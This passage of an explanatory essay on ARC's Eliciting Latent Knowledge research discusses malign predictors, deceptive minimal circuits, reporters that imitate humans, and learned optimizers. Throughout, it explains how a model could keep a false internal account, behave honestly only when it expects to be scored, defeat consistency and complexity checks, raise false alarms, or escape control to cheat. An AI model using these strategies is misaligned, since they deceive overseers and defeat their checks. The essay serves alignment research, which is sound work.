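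By ordinary reasoning, humanity would win the war, and the President would be glad to have fought it. But the Oracle reasons that pivotal decisions are rare in the real world, and that a brief simulation containing only an Oracle and its observations would take little compute. There could be millions of such simulations for every real case, so it concludes that it is probably in one of them. One likely reason to run them is to influence real Oracles that reason this way, by arranging for simulated Oracles to observe good results after the decisions the simulators prefer.

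The Oracle estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than humanity's. It therefore predicts that the simulators will favour the aliens and show an approving President if humanity gives in. It reports that giving in is more likely to lead to approval, and people in the real world lose their territory.

The Oracle's only goal is accuracy. Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for probabilities when people needed expected values, which also account for the stakes in each case. A decision about the border affects large parts of a real universe but almost nothing in a small simulation, so people who care about the total effects of their actions should give the real case far more weight than its probability alone would suggest. It would help somewhat if the Oracle assumed that the humans exist too, but Matolcsi thinks this wouldn't be enough, because a civilisation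 that wanted to influence the future of a universe might still need few resources to simulate everyone on Earth.

The version with the universal prior has the same structure. The simulators can run one simulation rather than many, at a place in their universe that is very easy to specify, which gives it a high weight. Matolcsi's version doesn't require anyone to compute an uncomputable prior, so it avoids the first part of nostalgebraist's objection. It does require a predictor that can reason about unseen civilisations and takes its conclusions literally. Matolcsi thinks none of this is likely to matter in the real world, at least in the intermediate term, and that truthful oracles are hard to build for more ordinary reasons.

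The Oracle is awkward to evaluate because it is malign by the definition used here for predictors, but a search of its internals for a hostile goal would find none. It is malign because its forecasts depend on what hypothetical manipulators want. A faithful reporter could still be useful, because it might reveal that the Oracle predicted approval only on the assumption that it was in a simulation.

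### Whether the smallest circuit could contain an adversary

The builder might hope to exclude malign predictors by penalising computation. In 2018, Christiano asked whether even the smallest circuit that performs a task could contain a reasoner working against its users. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations, and its size is the number of operations.

There is a natural argument that a trained predictor couldn't be adversarial. Suppose algorithm A makes good predictions, and algorithm B simulates some agents who decide to run A until the time comes to betray their users. B has to do everything A does and also work out what the agents want and when they should act. Deleting this extra work would leave a smaller circuit with the same performance, so B can't be the smallest circuit that performs that well.

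This doesn't work for program length. As in the 2016 argument, a few simple laws could produce the agents, who could then discover A, so a program for B might be shorter than a program for A. A penalty on length therefore does nothing to stop malign reasoners and may favour them, whereas a penalty on circuit size or running time at least penalises their extra thinking.

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, offers a construction to show that even the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive. Suppose a circuit receives a description of a new environment each time and must produce a strategy that does well there. Storing a strategy for every environment would take too many operations, so the smallest circuit might run a quick search and return the first strategy that passes a test. If strategies with aims of their own are quicker to find than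 harmless ones, the search will return one of those. Checking for hidden aims would make the circuit larger without improving its score. The adversary appears only when the search runs, so the circuit has no hostile part to delete.

An example of this kind shows that small size can't guarantee safety for every task. It doesn't show that the smallest circuit for forecasting a camera's footage would be hostile, or that search would find hostile strategies first in the tasks people care about. It is also weak evidence about what gradient descent will find, because trained networks are not the smallest circuits for their tasks.

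The strength of the penalty also matters. If a prior penalizes a program by one bit each time its running time doubles, the reasoner that began with a 20-bit lead stays ahead until it takes about a million times as long to run as the direct explanation. A mild penalty would therefore remove the reasoners that simulate universes but leave many others. A much harsher penalty would also remove slow but accurate models of the world, which could make the predictor too inaccurate to be competitive. A network of fixed size has a strict limit instead of a gradual penalty. A reasoner has to fit within that limit along with everything else the network needs for its forecast, but it faces no further penalty if it fits.

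### Whether to include the case

Anyone who accepts the better-priors argument has to include a malign predictor among the test cases, unless the builder can show that no learned reasoner could improve on the prior that training starts from. The builder could instead accept that a reasoner may appear and propose a way to control its goals. The builder would then have to explain why training would favor a reasoner that values accuracy for its own sake over one that values it only as a means to another goal.

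Someone persuaded by nostalgebraist's objection can drop the test case in which inhabitants of another universe write messages into the prior. The objection is much weaker against a reasoner that gradient descent builds inside a network. The breaker can still use this second case, provided they explain how the reasoner improves the forecasts and fits within the available computation.

Wyeth guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. ARC must still address the possibility, because its game counts any plausible failure. But a developer with a deadline could reasonably work on the human simulator first, since it can arise without hidden aims or an unusually capable predictor. Matolcsi's Oracle can wait even longer, until predictors can reason well about who might be simulating them.

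These arguments don't establish how likely gradient descent is to produce a malign predictor. Under ARC's standard, the builder must show that this can't happen, and a penalty on size or speed is not enough to show it. A proposal that assumes a benign predictor can still solve part of the problem, as ARC's contest allowed, but whoever deploys it will need other evidence that the predictor is benign.

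## Telling a dishonest reporter from a manipulative predictor

Suppose the forecast video shows the diamond on its pedestal and the reporter says the diamond is safe, but a thief is about to take it. The reporter may be a human simulator that ignored the predictor's latent knowledge, or a malign predictor may have supplied a false forecast. The user needs to know which, because retraining the reporter won't fix the predictor.

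Two plans show the difference. In the screen plan, a thief puts a picture over the camera lens to hide the theft. In the door plan, the vault opens its doors to a thief while the camera works normally. A benign predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show an undisturbed diamond under the screen plan and an empty pedestal under the door plan. A malign predictor with the goal of getting rid of the diamond might falsely forecast an undisturbed diamond under the door plan too.

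Christiano and colleagues work through the benign predictor with each kind of reporter. The combinations with a malign predictor extend their example. In every row, the forecast video shows a safe diamond.

| Predictor and plan | Reporter | "Is the diamond in the room?" | What the camera later shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, screen plan | Direct translator | No | A diamond | None: reject the plan |
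| Benign, screen plan | Human simulator | Yes | A diamond | Replace the reporter |
| Malign, door plan | Direct translator that reads the predictor's real expectations | No | An empty pedestal | Reject the plan and replace the predictor |
| Malign, door plan | Direct translator that reads a false account | Yes | An empty pedestal | Replace the predictor, or find where it keeps its real expectations |
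| Malign, door plan | Human simulator | Yes | An empty pedestal | Replace both |

Before the vault acts, the user can't tell three of these rows apart. Afterwards, someone can inspect the room. If the pedestal is empty but the camera still shows a diamond, the predictor forecast the footage correctly and the reporter was wrong about the room. If the camera also shows an empty pedestal, the predictor got the footage wrong, either through malice or by mistake.

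By then the diamond is gone, and an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the predictor is benign. A malign predictor could forecast the screen plan accurately but forecast disasters for all the safe plans. The vault would choose the screen plan, and nobody would carry out the safe plans to check those forecasts.

An honest reporter could expose a malign predictor before anyone acts. The user asks whether the diamond will be in the room and whether the camera will show what is really there. For the screen plan, the reporter answers no to both questions, which is consistent with the predicted video of a diamond. For the door plan, it answers no to the first and yes to the second. A working camera wouldn't show a diamond in an empty room, so the predicted video must be false, and the user has a reason to distrust the predictor as well as the plan.

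This works only if the reporter reads the predictor's real expectations. A malign predictor might keep a second, false account of the vault in the variables that the reporter translates. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's contest rules, a reader raised a related problem that can arise without malice. If the part of the predictor that produces the video does substantial reasoning after the point where the reporter branches off, it might contain information about a theft that even the direct translator can't access.

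Christiano and colleagues would still count a hidden second account as a failure, because their problem statement requires that the whole trained model not give an answer it unambiguously knows is worse than another. A reporter can therefore perfectly translate the variables it reads and still fail to elicit what the model knows. But if the predictor never computes where the diamond will be, no reporter can elicit that information. Matolcsi's Oracle is a similar case, because it does expect the approval it forecasts.

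### Penalties on complexity and computation time

Most proposals in the 2021 document try to fix the reporter. The honest and dishonest reporters fit error-free training answers equally well, so the builder penalizes some feature of the reporter's internal workings, and training should find whichever reporter has the lower penalty.

In its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center assumes that the predictor's Bayes net and the human's both reflect some underlying reality, and that there is a way to map between them. A malign predictor might instead have variables that reflect a reality it made up. Christiano and colleagues test the penalties only on benign predictors, so we can only infer what a malign one could do to each penalty.

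Eliciting Latent Knowledge starts with the reporter's complexity. A human simulator must contain the whole human model of the world, including how the concepts relate and how to draw inferences from them. A direct translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept among the predictor's variables. The builder could train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator would need rules for just a few concepts, but a human simulator would still need the entire human model to answer well.

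The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator stays the same length, because its length depends only on the human model, but there is no obvious limit on how long the translator might become. If the predictor represents the world in terms of fundamental physics, a rule for counting the people in a room has to work up from fields to atoms, molecules, solid objects and finally people.

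Christiano and colleagues make this precise with a world that runs on the Game of Life. Its inhabitants see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. The predictor tracks individual cells. To translate a question about an object, the reporter has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, so doubling the number of cells doubles the length of that part of the translator. The inhabitants' rule for the object hardly gets longer, so for large enough objects the human simulator is simpler than the translator.

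A malign predictor could make matters worse by storing the facts about the diamond in a needlessly complicated code. The human simulator never reads those facts, so the code wouldn't make it any longer. The code would use some of the predictor's capacity, which might limit this trick, but the breaker can win this round without the trick.

Penalising computation time gives the builder a better chance. A human simulator has to run inference through the human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out. Looking things up could also be slow in a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables, but the human simulator does the best inference it can, which might take an extremely long time.

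The breaker therefore assumes that the inference problems in training aren't very hard. Some problems are practically impossible, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but the translator has no advantage on these because it couldn't solve them either. The builder needs questions that are slow to answer by human reasoning but quick to answer from the predictor's results, with no other shortcut that would save the human simulator even more time. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that such a dataset exists. They would also accept translation being only a useful part of the fastest strategy, because the winning reporter would then contain a direct translator that they might be able to extract.

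This hope depends on how the predictor stores its results. A malign predictor could store a false account in variables that are easy to read and the true one in a form that takes a long time to unpack. The time penalty, though meant to encourage honesty, would then favour a reporter that reads the false account, which would help the predictor deceive people.

### Penalising the use of late variables

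The forecast video is the last thing the predictor computes. A human simulator needs the video to infer what a person would believe, but a direct translator can use variables that the predictor computed earlier. The builder could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation the predictor needed to produce the variables the reporter reads. The penalty also has to include the reporter's own computation, or the reporter could read only the initial inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

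Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen, steals the diamond and leaves, and much later the screen rips. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes it. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips in view of the camera, because a person's answer depends on that.

The breaker changes the order of events so that a very competent thief first tampers with the camera, making it always show a safe diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, a theft is still uncertain, but it is already certain that no human will believe one happened. A bad reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. It would stop right after the tampering and answer that the diamond is safe.

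Training produces this reporter only if the shortcut sometimes saves time on the training data. A reader commenting on the Alignment Research Center's contest rules thought this required the training data to include tampering. The reader offered a different counterexample that didn't require it, reasoning that alignment would be much easier if it only required keeping tampering out of the training data.

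Several contest entrants proposed other limits on what the reporter could read. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one that would restrict the reporter to a small, fixed set of variables for each question. But the predictor might store a list of claims about the world in some internal language, and the location of each claim might depend on what the predictor happened to detect first. Nobody could then choose the right variables in advance. If the reporter chooses them while reading, it can again stop early, as in the case of the competent thief.

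These proposals assume that the predictor computes what happens before it computes how things will look. That order is natural for a benign predictor that simulates events and then generates the video. A malign predictor that has decided to show a safe diamond could generate the video first and compute the diamond's real fate later, or not at all. The variables with the lowest penalty would then describe the false story. The published counterexample does not include this reversal, since its predictor is honest.

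### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by testing whether the 38th variable equals the 187th, which would give nonsense with a predictor that used those variables for something else. A human simulator would work with any predictor that represented the footage and actions in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works well with.

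A translator also contains information about the predictor, because someone who has the human model and a dictionary between the two models already knows a lot about what the predictor looks like. The translator's parameters could therefore also help describe the predictor, so that the predictor and translator together take fewer parameters to describe than the predictor and a human simulator.

A bad reporter can get around this by memorising the predictor. Before answering, it makes a quick spot check and outputs nonsense if the predictor isn't the one it memorised. Otherwise it answers as a human would. This reporter works with only one predictor and takes hardly any extra time to run.

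It does need extra parameters to memorise the predictor, but only a few if the predictor is simple to describe. A simulation of physics, for example, can have a huge number of variables that all follow the same few laws, so it would be simple enough to memorise but large enough to defeat the penalties on complexity and time. However, Christiano and colleagues note that the predictor also has to know what the world is like at the start, including everything it knows about human psychology. They doubt that this rescues the proposal but don't consider the question completely settled.

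Two contest proposals tried to catch the memorising reporter by asking how easily someone could modify it to work with other predictors. The Alignment Research Center answered that the reporter could be obfuscated, or scrambled so thoroughly that modifying it is as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch. The obfuscated reporter would be more complicated than the original, but it could still be simpler than a direct translator.

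A malign predictor could mislead us even if the reporter doesn't cheat, by maintaining a detailed model of an imaginary vault where nothing goes wrong. A reporter that translates this model depends on the predictor's exact structure, just as one that translates its real expectations does. The penalty can identify a reporter specific to this predictor, but that reporter may still read the wrong variables.

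### Comparing answers across inputs

A human simulator might give a convincing answer in each case and still be detectable when people compare its answers. For example, two plans might be nearly identical except that the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other. A reporter that describes tampering only when a person could have spotted it is probably a human simulator.

Sam Marks won a contest prize for a version of this idea. A thief tries to put up a screen in one second, then halves the time on each attempt until, on the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe". The builder could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. The Alignment Research Center replied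 that the predictor might describe the world in sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the meaning, so the direct translator's answers would jump as well.

Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example of a different check. On some set of inputs, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

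Let X be an innocent-looking feature of the plan, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory. This can corrupt nearby locations, which can be the first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor takes this into account and assigns tampering a 49% probability given X. The human notices X but doesn't see why it matters, and still assigns tampering 1%. Both assign the robber's defeat a 1% probability. So, given X, the probability that the diamond looks safe is about 50% for the predictor and 2% for the human.

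The human simulator takes the footage from the predictor and explains it as a human would. In the half of cases with X where the diamond looks safe, a human would think tampering and a real rescue about equally likely, since each had a 1% chance to begin with. The simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases with X, and a safe diamond in another 25%. It rarely reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage. The direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities.

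| Probabilities given X | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | about 0.25% | about 6% |

Christiano and colleagues put the human simulator's probability of both tampering and a safe diamond at 0.5%. That figure covers only cases where the diamond looks safe, so the probability across all cases with X is about 0.25%. Both figures are far below 6%, and this anticorrelation is the sign of a human simulator. The builder can ask the reporter about many inputs and penalise it when its answers show the anticorrelation. In other examples the telltale correlation is positive, so the builder first has to find out whether people over- or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe given X.

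An honest reporter can also produce a negative correlation, if the vault has the resources to stop the robber or tamper but not to do both. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that the human simulator's correlation will always be more negative if people underestimate how often the diamond looks safe. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's contest rules suspected an error here, because the simulator's answers don't depend on the correlation the predictor assigns to the two events. The commenter seems to be right. Suppose that given X the predictor assigns a 25% chance to each event and no chance to both happening together. The human simulator still reports both events in about 0.25% of cases, while the direct translator never does, so the direct translator's answers have a slightly more negative correlation. This doesn't affect the original example, but a check that simply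 penalised negative correlation would sometimes penalise an honest reporter.

The published counterexample is a reporter that learns to look consistent. It starts with the human simulator's answers, finds where they would produce a suspicious correlation, and adjusts them to offset it without changing what they imply about the footage. The direction of each adjustment depends on where the human model is wrong, and running the predictor on many inputs to find those errors would be slow. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reporter could use an intermediate model instead. If the human model has size N and the predictor has size $10^{12} \times N$, a model of size 2N might reveal many of the same human errors with a tiny fraction of the compute.

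They suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. But they call this argument far from conclusive. A dishonest reporter doesn't know which other inputs people will compare with the present one, and keeping false answers consistent across a huge number of possible inputs might be harder than telling the truth. They compare this to a result in complexity theory about questioning two provers who can't communicate. A weak verifier can check far more claims with two such provers than with one, because their answers have to be consistent even though neither knows what the other was asked.

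The check catches the human simulator because the simulator's answers combine two models that disagree. A malign predictor could produce its false account from a single accurate model by imagining that the robber fails and working out what would follow. Tampering, safety and appearance would then have the right correlations, and a faithful reporter would pass the check. The predictor could also behave honestly on nearly every input and switch to the false account only for the plan it cares about.

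The builder could reply that training on all those honest inputs ties the reporter to the variables the predictor relies on. To deceive the reporter, the predictor would have to put false values in those variables and keep a correct copy somewhere else for its own planning. The breaker would then have to explain where the copy is and why training allowed it. Neither side of this exchange appears in the 2021 document, but the breaker's story seems plausible enough to leave the case unresolved.

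### Why ARC put the benign predictor first

In its announcement, ARC said the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues call this problem the "base case" because they expect any solution for a predictor with learned optimization to build on a solution for a predictor without it.

If a predictor trains a small model of its own while making a forecast, finding out what that inner model knows requires solving a smaller version of ELK inside the predictor. It is hard to say how to encourage the predictor to do this before anyone knows what a solution looks like, but researchers can work on the simple case without thinking about inner models. Christiano and colleagues have some preliminary ideas for learned optimizers but say they have very little idea how hard that case will be.

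They also think the work could carry over to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training and seeks power once deployed. The builder again needs something other than the training loss to make training more likely to produce the honest model.

This is a good argument for the order of research, but their examples of learned optimizers aren't hostile. If the reasoner were hostile, each of the five penalties might select a reporter that translates a false account, so solving the base case might not be enough. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that their methods are already close to solving the mapping problem, and that most of what remains is a form of learned optimization. If so, the base case contains less of the difficulty than its name suggests.

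*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an approach for someone who is given a powerful AI today and has little time to prepare. They would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. Even if only one raises an alarm, that reporter probably isn't imitating a human who sees nothing wrong. They would also train some reporters on data the predictor had never seen, so that the predictor couldn't be sure what the human evaluators could notice. According to the report, this might work in straightforward cases, but would "almost certainly break down" for large enough models with learned optimization.

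## Getting answers from a predictor that plans or learns internally

Learned optimizers make ELK harder even when they aren't hostile. The predictor may build or consult a second model while it makes a forecast, and the knowledge people want may be in that model. A reporter that can translate the predictor may be unable to translate the second model. Christiano and colleagues discuss this in an appendix of preliminary thoughts that they advise most readers to skip. They describe two cases and suggest three ways of dealing with each.

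Most internal reasoning falls under neither case. If a predictor makes logical deductions, for example, each deduction does much the same job as a step of inference in a Bayes net, so a direct translator could still learn what the predictor's symbols mean. This should also hold if the predictor uses rules of thumb to choose its next deduction. In a sense every predictor discussed so far is an optimizer, since inference in a Bayes net is already a kind of optimization. The new difficulty arises when the optimization involves another learned model that may be opaque.

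### A predictor that trains its own model

Suppose the predictor sees footage of a vault full of unfamiliar machinery and trains a small model to simulate how the machinery will move. In this inner model, variable 12 might represent whether the latch on the diamond's case is loose. For the next vault, the predictor trains a new inner model in which variable 12 represents the position of a crane. Training has fixed the meanings of the predictor's own variables, so a reporter can store a dictionary for them. But each inner model is created only after the predictor sees the input, so the reporter has to learn a new translation every time.

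The predictor is already solving a learning problem for every input. If learning a reporter adds little to the compute needed to learn a predictor, it should also add little when done for each input.

The harder problem is which inner reporter the outer reporter will learn. The builder hopes that the outer reporter will apply ELK to the inner model, but it might instead use plain gradient descent to train an inner reporter that answers as a human would. Christiano and colleagues call this the meta-human-simulator. ARC's researchers would use a special method to train the outer reporter because they don't want a human simulator, but a reporter trained only to get a low loss has no such reason to use one on the inner model.

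A penalty that works on the outer reporter may have almost no effect on the inner one. Suppose penalising computation time is enough to favour a direct translator as the outer reporter. When the outer reporter trains an inner one, its computation time includes that training, which takes, say, a million steps. An inner direct translator then answers in 100 steps and an inner human simulator in 500. The totals are 1,000,100 and 1,000,500, so if training the inner translator takes even 1% longer, the meta-human-simulator has the lower penalty.

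### A predictor that plans its calculations

In the second case, the predictor uses an inner model to choose which calculations to do on its scratch pad. If the inner model represents that a thief will cover the lens with a picture of the undisturbed room, the way to forecast the footage that takes the least computation might be to copy the last real frame repeatedly. The scratch pad would then contain nothing about a thief, so a reporter that read only the scratch pad would find no sign of one.

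The same planning could produce the reporter's answers. If asked whether the diamond is in the room, the predictor would use its inner model to find the answer with the lowest expected loss. In training, that is the answer a human labeller would give, so the predictor would reason about the labeller and act as a human simulator, even though its inner model represents the theft.

If the planner runs a learning algorithm on the scratch pad, the scratch pad may also acquire latent knowledge of its own. The builder then has two smaller ELK problems, one for the inner model and one for whatever the algorithm learns. Christiano and colleagues expect a realistic AI to contain a complicated mess of many such models, but they see no particular reason why this would make the problem impossible. They suspect both cases need the same treatment but don't yet know how to unify them.

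### Giving people the inner model

One suggested remedy is imitative generalization, which searches for the explanation that best helps people make predictions. For a predictor that trains its own model, it would look for a way to identify where the inner learning happens. During training, people would use this information to apply ELK to the inner model themselves, and then label questions they couldn't otherwise answer. In the vault of unfamiliar machinery, they might discover that the latch is loose although nothing in the footage shows it. A meta-human-simulator would get that question wrong, so the training data would then favour the honest strategy.

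This works only if it is easier to learn where the inner learner is than to learn how to train an inner reporter. Christiano and colleagues hope this is true, because a system that trains an inner reporter has to find the inner learner first. But they would judge the result by how good the outer reporter is, most likely using the objective from a solution to the base case, and nobody has such a solution. People also can't help with every question after training, so the reporter would have to learn enough about them to do their part of the method itself.

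For a predictor that plans, the builder would search for the inner model in a form that people can use. The full predictor has to specify both this model and the machinery that plans with it. If the model takes 80 bits and the machinery takes 30, the full predictor takes 110, so the inner model alone has a 30-bit advantage. People with AI assistants would do the planning instead. The builder would then apply ELK directly to the inner model and train the final system to imitate people who could already elicit that model's knowledge.

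The advantage disappears if the assisted people plan much worse than the machinery did, or if a usable form of the model is too long. For example, if making the inner model usable took 40 extra bits, it would take 120 bits in total and the original predictor would be shorter again. People may also face an ontology mismatch with the inner model, which returns them to the base case of ELK.

Christiano and colleagues have a related proposal for a reporter that is itself a learned optimizer. They think it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties could force even a bad reporter to work out the direct translation. The bad reporter would combine the translation with shortcuts, such as stopping as soon as it can tell what people will believe. An assisted human could also try to answer the training questions with the lowest possible penalty, using whatever helpful translations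 and shortcuts the search supplied. When the answers mattered, the human would use the translation and drop the shortcuts. The drawback is again that putting these tricks in a form people can use may take more resources than building them into an agent.

### Asking for a certificate

Another suggestion is to use a solution to ELK to produce certificates, which are evidence that an answer is good. Suppose researchers knew that the direct translator was the fastest function that answers a broad range of questions well. Evidence that an answer came from the fastest such function would then be a reason to trust it. Outer training provides this evidence by searching for a fast reporter. When the knowledge is in an inner model, the builder could ask the reporter to run a similar search internally and supply the evidence along with its answer.

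A planner could be trained the same way. To produce a good certificate, it would have to solve ELK for its inner model, so searching for low loss would lead it to an honest answer. Christiano and colleagues think certificates are plausible, at least for the inner learner, but see "huge questions and uncertainties". For example, a realistic certificate would probably have to combine evidence from the outer and inner searches.

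Even a valid certificate would support the wrong answer if the fastest reporter is a human simulator, and the breaker has already described predictors for which this is true. Certificates may also be hard to check, because someone can easily time the function that the reporter found but can't easily confirm that no faster function exists. A planner that searches for low loss could therefore settle for a slower function that happens to pass the check.

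### Relying on the outer method

The builder could also hope that the outer method carries over to the inner level unchanged. Christiano and colleagues call a method that does this "reflective". For instance, a penalty that makes the outer reporter rely on variables the predictor computes early might make the inner reporter do the same with the inner model. They don't find this particularly plausible for any rule they considered. With the early-variables penalty, as in the example of the million steps, searching for the inner reporter takes far more computation than using it, so the penalty has little to do with how the inner reporter works. They consider reflectiveness a sign of a good method, but they expect to solve the base case first and then find out whether the solution is reflective.

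Christiano and colleagues have a stronger reason to doubt this remedy for planners. A powerful enough model probably knows whether an input could plausibly have appeared in training. If all the training plans came from a weak AI and the reporter now gets a plan too intricate for anyone to have labelled, a planner that seeks only low loss can infer that its answer won't be scored. Its objective then gives it no reason to answer truthfully, and they think it could well "generalize pathologically".

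The builder might respond by labelling a random sample of inputs from real use, so that the planner could never rule out that an answer would count. This would help when someone can settle the question later, for example by inspecting the room, but not when nobody can ever discover the tampering. A planner that understood its overseers could tell the two cases apart.

### A planner with further aims

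A planner that optimizes only for low loss gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth on inputs it correctly predicts nobody will score. A planner with the goal of getting the diamond stolen does gain by lying, and those inputs are its best opportunity. Both cases in the appendix involve either a planner of the first kind or inner learning with no hostile goal.

Imitative generalization goes furthest towards the second kind. The thief's accomplice consists of an inner model, some planning machinery and an aim. People would keep the model and replace the rest, provided the model didn't contain another planner with its own aims. A certificate offers less protection because a planner with further aims would look for any certificate that passed the check, so the check would have to withstand deliberate attack. Doing nothing offers the least protection, since it relies on the planner behaving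 the same way on inputs it knows nobody will score.

A learned optimizer could also design a new kind of AI and run it on the scratch pad. Christiano and colleagues leave aligning such systems to future people and AIs, but this requires an AI that is motivated to solve the problem. They believe imitative generalization would clearly produce such an AI, but find it very hard to say whether the other two remedies would.

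In practice, the two kinds of planner may not stay separate. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano distinguishes models that seek reward from models that scheme for long-term goals, and thinks either could try to take over. A powerful reward-seeker might escape human control so that it could cheat without penalty. A predictor that sought only low loss could likewise have a reason to interfere with whoever scored its answers. Christiano also worries that gradient descent could cause a smart enough system to drift into ambitious long-term goals. If the system then did whatever it took to look aligned, training would reinforce the change and might make the system smarter without correcting its goals.

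The practical fallback of training many reporters and heeding any alarm doesn't solve this. Christiano and colleagues expect it to "almost certainly break down" for large learned optimizers, and they are pessimistic about such models without further research or a good deal of work on implementation. They also warn that a lone alarm is not good evidence if training has optimized any reporter to say alarming things. A reporter with aims of its own could raise false alarms about every safe plan, so that people would distrust the alarms or accept the one plan it didn't flag.

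### ARC's later approach

By the end of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had adopted an approach that uses an explanation of a model's normal outputs to test new ones. One of ARC's examples is a video predictor that plans, choosing its outputs to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. It forecasts accurately in training because it needs to survive, and after deployment it gives false forecasts to help a robot rebellion.

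During training, this predictor's outputs vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. After deployment, its outputs vary with its strategy. ARC hopes a test could detect this change in mechanism, which might not require anyone to translate the inner model into human concepts. The same test might also identify an honest predictor that thinks it is in a simulation and expects its simulators to introduce errors at key moments, much like Matolcsi's Oracle.

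Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, described the aim as getting a warning of treacherous turns, in which a model that has behaved well begins to act against its users. The Alignment Research Center was cautious about this. Its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* presents a plan for ELK "and maybe also deceptive alignment", and identifies finding the explanations as the main technical risk.

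The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since extended the plan from detecting bad behaviour to training against it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how researchers would use facts about a model's learned algorithm to estimate how likely it is to fail catastrophically, then train the model to lower that estimate, without first having to observe a catastrophe. This bears on the doubt about relying on the outer method, because a planner couldn't get a low estimate just by behaving well on inputs it recognised from training.

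The method would still need something to decide which outputs are catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that if another model makes this decision, a smarter model could fool it. This is close to the original problem, since people again need to judge an output using knowledge that only the smarter model has. ARC believes its agenda can deal with this problem.

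Christiano's current plan also addresses the planner that recognises its training inputs. In *Returning to ARC*, he hopes to predict when a model's accuracy will fall, for instance "because it only tells the truth when it believes it is being trained". This depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still thinks explanations could help define training objectives in terms of what causes a model's outputs, as in the diamond example, but ARC hasn't spent much time on this lately because finding any explanations is probably the harder problem.

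## Learning the prior from human judgment

A malign reasoner has its best opportunity when the predictor starts from a poor prior. Christiano preferred to solve this with a prior that no reasoner could improve on, and in *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) he proposes getting one from people. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021). She calls it more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

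### Searching for an explanation that people can use

Suppose a dataset D contains questions x with known answers y, and people want answers to questions in another set, D\*. In Christiano's example, D contains forecasts from the last few years, and D\* contains questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The usual approach is to train a network on D and run it on D\*. Its answers on D\* then depend partly on the implicit prior of neural networks, which has little to do with what a thoughtful person would conclude from the data.

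If both sets were small, one could hire that person to study D and answer the questions in D\*. If only D\* was large, they could answer a random sample of the questions, and a network could learn to imitate their answers on the rest. The problem is hard when D has billions of examples, because nobody can read them all.

For this case, Christiano wants a computer to search for a text, z, that sums up the lessons of D in a few pages. It might contain methods for extrapolating trends, some background assumptions, and estimates of various quantities. The procedure goes roughly like this:

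1. People judge how plausible different texts are on their face, before looking at D. A model learns to imitate these judgments, which gives $\text{Prior}_H(z)$.
2. People look at one example from D at a time and judge how likely the answer y is, taking z as true. A model learns to imitate these judgments too, which gives $P_H(y \mid x, z)$.
3. The computer searches for the text z\* with the highest total score:

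$$\log \text{Prior}_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)$$

4. As the search moves on to new texts, people judge some of those as well, so that the models stay accurate for the texts under consideration.
5. People use z\* to answer a random sample of the questions in D\*. A model learns to imitate them and answers the remaining questions with $P_H(y^* \mid x^*, z^*)$.

The search depends only on differences in score, so Barnes would ask people which of two texts is more plausible. This is easier than assigning a probability to either.

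In an April 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes introduced imitative generalization through a weakness of debate, a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. One debater might know from experience that a certain kind of physics problem is easier to solve correctly with conservation of energy than by adding up forces. Its only argument for this is its record on past problems, and going through the whole record whenever the claim comes up would be impractical. Imitative generalization goes through the data once and puts the lesson in z, where the debaters can cite it.

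### How the score relates to Bayesian inference

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayesian updating into a sum. If z is a single hypothesis and the examples are independent given z, the score above is the logarithm of z's posterior probability, up to a constant. The search then finds the hypothesis that a person would consider most probable if they could take in all of D and update correctly.

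Christiano and Barnes want something more flexible. Barnes told Filan that the search should produce the best distribution over hypotheses, not a single best guess. For example, z might be the statement that the average number of people each patient infects is between 2 and 3. The plausibility term then becomes a penalty for how far z departs from the person's prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the person's prior was spread evenly between 0 and 8, narrowing it to the range from 2 to 3 adds a penalty of 3 bits, because the new range is an eighth as wide. The search will narrow the range only if this improves the predictions by more than 3 bits.

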